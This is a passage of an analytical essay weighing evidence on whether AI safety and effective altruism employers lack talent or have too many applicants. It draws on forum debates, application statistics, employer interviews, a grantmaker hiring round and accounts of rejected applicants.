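The arithmetic supports this. If all 715 jobs drew 300 applicants each, they would receive about 215,000 applications. Bella estimated that 5,000 to 10,000 people consider themselves effective altruists, so each would have to send 21 to 43 applications, about as many as Ball sent, or more. Ball replied that she meant all applicants, not just members of the movement, and asked whether any paid job on the board really drew very few. Bella didn't know, because the employers hold that information.

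The record of 500 is therefore weak evidence about the other jobs on the board. Ball's 25 roles aren't a representative sample either, because she chose jobs that suited her. She described most jobs in the movement as ordinary business functions such as marketing and fundraising, which many people outside it can also do. Hiring for an information security specialist might be very different.

Lauren, the animal advocacy recruiter in the thread, agreed with part of Ball's case. She said the movement had gained many talented people in the past few years and did not have enough high-impact jobs for them all. Her organisation, Animal Advocacy Careers, had responded by promoting donations and policy careers as well as charity jobs. But she thought employers still struggled to find people with particular skills, which she considered a separate problem.

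Her evidence was that 18% of high-impact roles were reposted, against 2.5% of the rest. About 380 of the 3,000 roles in her data were high-impact, so nearly 70 jobs were reposted in each group. However, her organisation defined high-impact roles partly by whether they needed skills already known to be scarce. Employers were therefore very likely to find those jobs harder to fill, and the gap is weak evidence about high-impact work in general.

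In another reply, a commenter cited a 2024 survey in which leading figures in effective altruism gave high priority to leadership, people management and developing strategy, and less to general research skills, forecasting, software engineering and philosophy. The commenter had seen the same pattern as an employer, with dozens or even hundreds of people they would gladly hire as researchers but very few who could set a research strategy and carry it out on their own. This would explain both Ball's experience and the employers' complaints, at least in research.

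### Low-effort and AI-written applications

People on both sides suspect that AI tools have inflated application counts. In a comment on *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, AnonSoothsayer, a harsh critic of AI safety employers, accepted that most applications were AI-written "slop" from people who knew nothing about the field, but still expected at least ten qualified applicants for every role. AnonSoothsayer gave no data for either estimate.

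Employers elsewhere have seen a similar rise. Among Ashby's customers, applications per hire more than doubled between early 2021 and late 2024. The figure had fallen about 9% by early 2026, even though AI tools had improved a great deal. AI probably explains part of the rise, but a weaker job market or simpler online forms could also have contributed, and Ashby's totals don't separate these causes.

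AI tools can lower acceptance rates even if the number of job seekers stays the same. Suppose 1,000 people each apply for ten of 50 jobs, an average of 200 applications per job. If an AI tool lets them each apply for 20 jobs in the same time, the average rises to 400. Employers still hire the same number of people, so the acceptance rate halves from 0.5% to 0.25%.

Some of the increase may also come from strong candidates. Ball thought that cuts to US foreign aid had sent experienced people into the movement's job market. We would need to know how many of an employer's extra applicants reach the later stages of its hiring process to tell whether they are mostly weak candidates. If applications triple but the number of people who pass a demanding work test stays the same, the employer has gained very little choice.

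Counting AI-written applications would not show how many applicants are capable, because capable people may also use AI to fill in forms. MATS's first screen removed fewer than one in ten applications, so outsiders can't assume that most applications are worthless.

### Urgent problems and selective employers

Other critics object less to the claim of a shortage than to employers making it alongside claims of urgency. In *80,000 Hours says we need more people*, Nicolae asked why organisations with money did not create more jobs if the world had only five or ten years to solve these problems. Hundreds of people with excellent credentials were applying for each vacancy, which to Nicolae looked like a normal business that already had enough staff.

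Conor, who manages the 80,000 Hours job board, gave two explanations. Many applicants have great credentials but lack specific skills or detailed knowledge of AI safety or effective altruism that a job requires. Organisations may also be unable to manage more people, even if the problem they work on needs them.

Nicolae was not satisfied with either. Technology companies hired aggressively during the COVID-19 pandemic and were willing to train people who weren't a perfect fit, and Nicolae thought employers behave this way when they urgently need staff. Nicolae also argued that if management is the obstacle, organisations should be spending much more on middle managers and training.

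One weakness of the comparison is that a charity with eight employees can't spread the risk of a bad hire the way a company with tens of thousands of staff can, and such a hire may take up much of its managers' time. Another commenter raised this when someone cited Google's approach to hiring. But Nicolae's second point still holds. An organisation that can't absorb more junior staff should say that it needs managers rather than people in general.

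One commenter compared the situation to a restaurant that advertises its tacos all over the city and runs out after 50 customers. People who drove across town and got none would be annoyed, even though the tacos were as good as advertised. The commenter thought the restaurant could keep advertising but should mention the limit.

However, advertising the limit could put off the wrong people. Bella argued in Ball's thread that some applicants, more often women and people from ethnic minorities, rule themselves out of jobs they would do well. Ball, who belongs to both groups, replied that people may be the best judges of their own fit.

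Kidd, the chief executive of MATS, defended the calls for urgency in a separate exchange in late 2025 or 2026. His critics had compared AI safety employers with Google and Harvard, and one had claimed that Coefficient Giving regularly turned away competent, overqualified applicants. Kidd asked what evidence they had for this.

He thought the comparison was misleading because Google and Harvard are large, pay well or have high status, and don't need such unusual combinations of skills. One could also argue that AI safety has a moral duty to grow quickly, which Google and Harvard do not. He thought the field was growing slowly because it had too few strong founders, field-builders (people who recruit and train others) and grantmakers. In his view this had produced a small, elite job market, and he hoped it would become one with room for many more people.

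Kidd sympathized with people who gave up on AI safety after failing to get in. With only 2,000 to 4,000 full-time workers, the field had few second-choice employers. For many rejected applicants, the best alternative was a computer science doctorate or an ordinary technology job, which he thought could be deeply unsatisfying for someone who expects human-level AI soon. He liked the idea of publishing application statistics.

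The lack of second choices helps explain why rejection is so frustrating, but it also strengthens the critics' case. Someone who prepares for a career at Google can use the same skills at another company. Someone who spends a year preparing for AI safety may find that preparation much less useful elsewhere, so an exaggerated claim about demand does them more harm. Kidd's defence is also weaker for operations jobs, since he acknowledged that many of them don't need specialist knowledge.

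### Would fewer applicants do as well?

Another commenter in the 80,000 Hours thread thought that if only a tenth as many people applied, the best of them would be almost as good. Someone else liked the idea of closing applications after, say, the first 70.

We can roughly estimate the loss by assuming that applicants' future performance follows a bell curve and that the employer's assessment has a correlation of 0.4 with it. If the employer hires the top scorer from a random 100 applicants, that person will on average perform 1.0 standard deviation above the mean, better than about 84% of applicants. The top scorer from 1,000 applicants will on average perform 1.3 standard deviations above the mean, better than about 90%.

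The gain is modest, and if each form takes two hours, it takes the 900 extra applicants 1,800 hours in total. The gain would be larger if a few people are many times as productive as everyone else, as one person in Ball's thread believed. It would also be larger if the 100 were weaker than a random tenth of the applicants. They might be, because closing applications early favours people who are already watching the job boards, and the experienced people employers most want may be less likely to watch them.

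### What employers say they lack

Application counts can't show whether employers found the people they wanted. The main evidence on that comes from employers, who benefit from having more applicants and don't lose the time that rejected applicants spend applying.

MATS has interviewed employers twice. *Talent Needs of Technical AI Safety Teams*, by yams, Jones and colleagues, covers 31 interviews from the winter and spring of 2024 with senior researchers, heads of organisations, funders and policy experts. In the last quarter of 2025, John Teichman interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders about the staff they needed, what limited their hiring and which skills were missing.

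Teichman found that technical organisations mainly lacked senior researchers who could supervise others. Such a shortage can produce a surplus of junior researchers. For example, a group with four senior researchers who can each supervise three juniors has 12 junior places. If 100 good juniors apply, it must turn away 88, however much money it has.

It also makes employers more selective. An organisation that can't spare anyone to train a new hire looks for people who need very little supervision, and it relies heavily on references from colleagues it trusts. Some of the larger organisations did have the capacity to grow, but their own rules on staff numbers stopped them.

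AI may be making beginners' prospects worse. Teichman's interviewees said experienced engineers got much more out of AI coding tools because they could recognise badly designed code, which juniors often accepted. Organisations expected to need fewer people for junior technical work within two to five years, and more who could choose good research questions and direct AI systems. For policy jobs, they most wanted people who had worked in government and understood how it makes decisions.

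The study summarises impressions. It doesn't give the number of interviewees who held each view, how long their vacancies had been open or how many searches had failed. It covers few policy organisations, and Teichman said that MATS had not formally checked how well the 2024 findings held up. MATS has an interest in the findings because it trains researchers for these employers, and the study ends with an appeal for donations.

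In May 2026, Weronika Zurek reviewed about three years of writing on the subject in *Talent Constraints in AI Safety*, adding five interviews with senior operations staff and some unpublished research on fellowships. Zurek expected 2,000 to 2,500 people to finish technical fellowships in 2026, which is at least half of Kidd's estimate of the field's existing workforce. Some people do more than one fellowship and others already have jobs, but employers would still have to grow very fast to hire most of the rest.

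Zurek nevertheless found that many fellowships, including several in policy, accepted fewer people than they had room for. Zurek thought this might mean that too few applicants to the policy programmes met the basic requirements. An empty place is better evidence of a shortage than an employer's opinion, because the programme loses something by leaving it empty. But empty places may also result from standards that are too high or a poor selection process, and Zurek has not yet published the numbers.

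The review describes a sharper mismatch in generalist jobs, which include operations and field-building. Many of these openings seem to attract hundreds of applicants, almost none of whom meet the employer's expectations. Heads of operations are especially scarce, because candidates tend to have either experience or a strong commitment to AI safety, but not both. Without a head of operations, an organisation may be unable to hire the researchers it has money for.

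Zurek also heard of a few organisations that had looked for a leader for a long time, but found no solid evidence of a shortage of founders. Such shortages are hard to see, partly because a researcher may take over as director out of duty when nobody suitable applies, which fills the post even though the search failed.

Zurek told one commenter that people with field-building experience outside AI safety are hard to find because they have no common job title or professional network. Another reader of the review disagreed, noting that environmental, labour and social justice movements have employed organisers for decades, and suspected that AI safety employers had not looked there. If so, some employers lack suitable applicants because of how they recruit, and could get more without more people learning the skills.

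Zurek had been in AI safety for only four months and warned that the review relied heavily on material from MATS, Kidd and grantmakers at Coefficient Giving. Kidd also advised on Teichman's study and gave Zurek feedback, and Coefficient Giving helps fund MATS. Because of these ties, agreement among the sources is weaker evidence than agreement among independent sources would be.

Employers' hiring sometimes matches what they say about a shortage. Zurek thought research managers, who support researchers and keep projects on track, were among the hardest people to find. In *Research Manager* (2026), a job advertisement updated in late October, MATS asks for two to five years' experience and says it will keep hiring for later rounds. MATS may still be hiring because good candidates are scarce, or because it is growing.

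### The grantmaker shortage with 1,500 applicants

Both sides cite Coefficient Giving's spring 2026 round. In May, Muehlhauser announced that the organisation had extended the deadline because it had too few applications. On 25 June a commenter called schizoid rentoid posted what they said was the organisation's rejection email, which put the total at over 1,500 applications.

If Coefficient Giving filled ten posts, it hired at most 0.7% of its applicants. schizoid rentoid considered the "bottleneck" imaginary and called claims of a talent shortage a bait-and-switch. They also agreed with another person that falsely claiming a shortage is immoral because it leads people to do a lot of unpaid work in the hope of a job.

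The two statements don't necessarily conflict. The 1,500 includes everyone who applied after the extension, some of them perhaps because of Muehlhauser's appeal, and it covers posts in biosecurity as well as AI. AnonSoothsayer suspected that the organisation had extended the deadline to make its acceptance rate look more impressive, but offered no evidence. (The same commenter joked that employers boast of accepting 0.02% of applicants. To hire ten people at that rate, Coefficient Giving would have needed 50,000 applications.)

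The number of the 1,500 applicants who could have done the job matters more. When a reader of Muehlhauser's post asked why the organisation did not offer jobs to its runners-up, he said that it sometimes did. He added that often too few applicants were above the bar, as far as it could tell without spending much more time on each one. He defended the high bar partly by saying that managers' time was scarce.

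Other readers thought this was a poor reason to leave millions of dollars unspent, and one suggested hiring more managers. Muehlhauser had written that a new AI grantmaker would probably direct more than $30 million in the first year, and that with one fewer grantmaker the money would usually sit in an account for another year. If a year's delay made that $30 million worth 20% less to the cause, hiring someone whose grants were 10% less valuable would be better than hiring nobody, ignoring the time needed to manage them. The case for a lower hiring bar is stronger when the problem is more urgent, because delay then does more harm.

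Grants can also do harm, however. One commenter thought an earlier grant by the same funder to OpenAI looked terrible in hindsight, and took this as a reason to be careful. A weak grantmaker who funded one seriously harmful project could easily cancel out the benefit of spending the rest of the money sooner.

Marcus Abramovitch questioned whether the field needed more grantmakers. He estimated that AI safety had 1,400 full-time workers and 50 grantmakers, or 28 workers per grantmaker. If an average organisation has ten staff, each grantmaker would cover only about three organisations. Kidd's estimate of the workforce and Hazell's rough count of 30 to 60 grantmakers would give between 33 and 133 workers per grantmaker.

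A grantmaker at Coefficient Giving replied that Abramovitch's workforce estimate was too low and that he had made the wrong comparison, because grantmakers also look for people who could work in AI safety if someone funded them. Creating a new project takes far more time than renewing an existing grant. Abramovitch was not convinced. He thought that if money was plentiful and projects were scarce, some grantmakers should leave to run projects themselves.

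Another commenter, Aaron Scher, set out four situations to show when more grantmakers would help.

| | Plenty of money | Little money |
|---|---|---|
| Many strong proposals | Existing staff can accept more of them, though more staff could catch harmful ones | A few grantmakers are needed to choose well |
| Few strong proposals | Unclear: staff could create new projects, or leave to do the work themselves | Staff should raise money or do the work themselves |

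Scher thought that Coefficient Giving was in the bottom-left box. In that case, the value of an additional grantmaker depends mainly on how often grantmakers succeed in starting good projects that would not otherwise exist. Muehlhauser reported strong success with this, but Scher had not seen enough evidence to be confident.

Vacancies that a funder cannot fill cause little loss if the extra staff would have achieved little. Hazell described plausible proposals that waited too long or were turned down for lack of staff, which suggests that the loss is real, although he did not say how many there were. 80,000 Hours' *Grantmaking for AI safety* likewise warns that much of the new money for the field could take years to spend, and discloses that Coefficient Giving is 80,000 Hours' main funder.

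### What happens to rejected applicants

What rejected applicants do next matters if many of them are capable. *Rejected from all the EA jobs you applied for*, a 2025 forum post, argues that even 30 rejections are weak evidence that someone can't have a useful career. It describes two people who had no success at first. One worked in communications in the public and private sectors for three or four years and now leads communications at the School of Moral Ambition, which encourages people to take up careers that do good. The other, Richie, retrained in data science and spent three years as an AI consultant. He then joined Bryant Research, which supports animal advocacy, and became its director of research.

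These cases show that a rejected applicant may turn out to be valuable, but the author chose them because both people had come back. We can't use them to estimate how many people leave and never return. They also don't show that the employers made a mistake, since both people gained new experience in the meantime.

The advice to gain experience elsewhere is also of little use to people who already have it. A commenter with more than nine years of work experience suspected that employers preferred younger people who had been in the movement since university. Someone in the 80,000 Hours thread had heard much the same from many mid-career professionals, and thought employers gave too much weight to past involvement in effective altruism. If they are right, some organisations that complain of a lack of experienced staff are turning away experienced applicants.

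*Experience of a 'generalist' transitioning into AI safety in 2026* describes talented professionals who spent months learning, volunteering and meeting people, then gave up and found work in other sectors. The author wonders whether the field is selecting for people who can withstand a long period of uncertainty. That would favour applicants with savings and no dependants, who aren't necessarily the most capable.

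Others leave much earlier. According to *On revolutionary love in AI safety*, one student spent over two hours applying for a university club's introductory course, lost interest in AI safety after failing to get in, and turned to ordinary machine learning work. *Stop Applying And Get To Work*, whose writer stayed in the field after about seven months of putting applications first, urges people who can afford it to start their own projects instead.

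These are individual stories, mostly from people who cared enough to write them. Julia Michaels surveyed 91 job seekers in 2024, but nobody appears to have followed everyone rejected in a particular round to see who left the field, who found similar work and who got in later. Thomas-Walters found no such follow-up among AI safety training programmes, and employers in the movement don't appear to have published one either, so no one knows how many good people the field loses this way.

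Better rejection letters could help with this. In 2026, a writer who had compared letters from more than 20 organisations proposed giving different advice to four groups of unsuccessful applicants: near misses, people who need more training, people who applied for the wrong kind of work, and long shots. The writer thought every programme should at least have separate letters for near misses and long shots.

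Some programmes already do something similar. SPAR sends a separate letter to the top 10% of the applicants it rejects. Horizon invites some of its best unsuccessful applicants to an expenses-paid workshop in Washington and adds them to lists of promising candidates.

If programmes published how many near-miss letters and ordinary rejections they sent, outsiders could estimate the talent surplus directly. A fellowship with 1,000 applicants and 40 places has a 4% acceptance rate whether it sends 60 near-miss letters or five. Organisers would have to reserve near-miss letters for applicants who came close, because it is tempting to tell any disappointed applicant that they did.

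In a comment on Muehlhauser's post, Peter Slattery suggested going further and letting promising people make small grants before they apply for a full-time job. Coefficient Giving could then judge them on their grants as well as on a form and a short test. If it included some of the people it had just rejected, it would also learn how many of them could have done the work.
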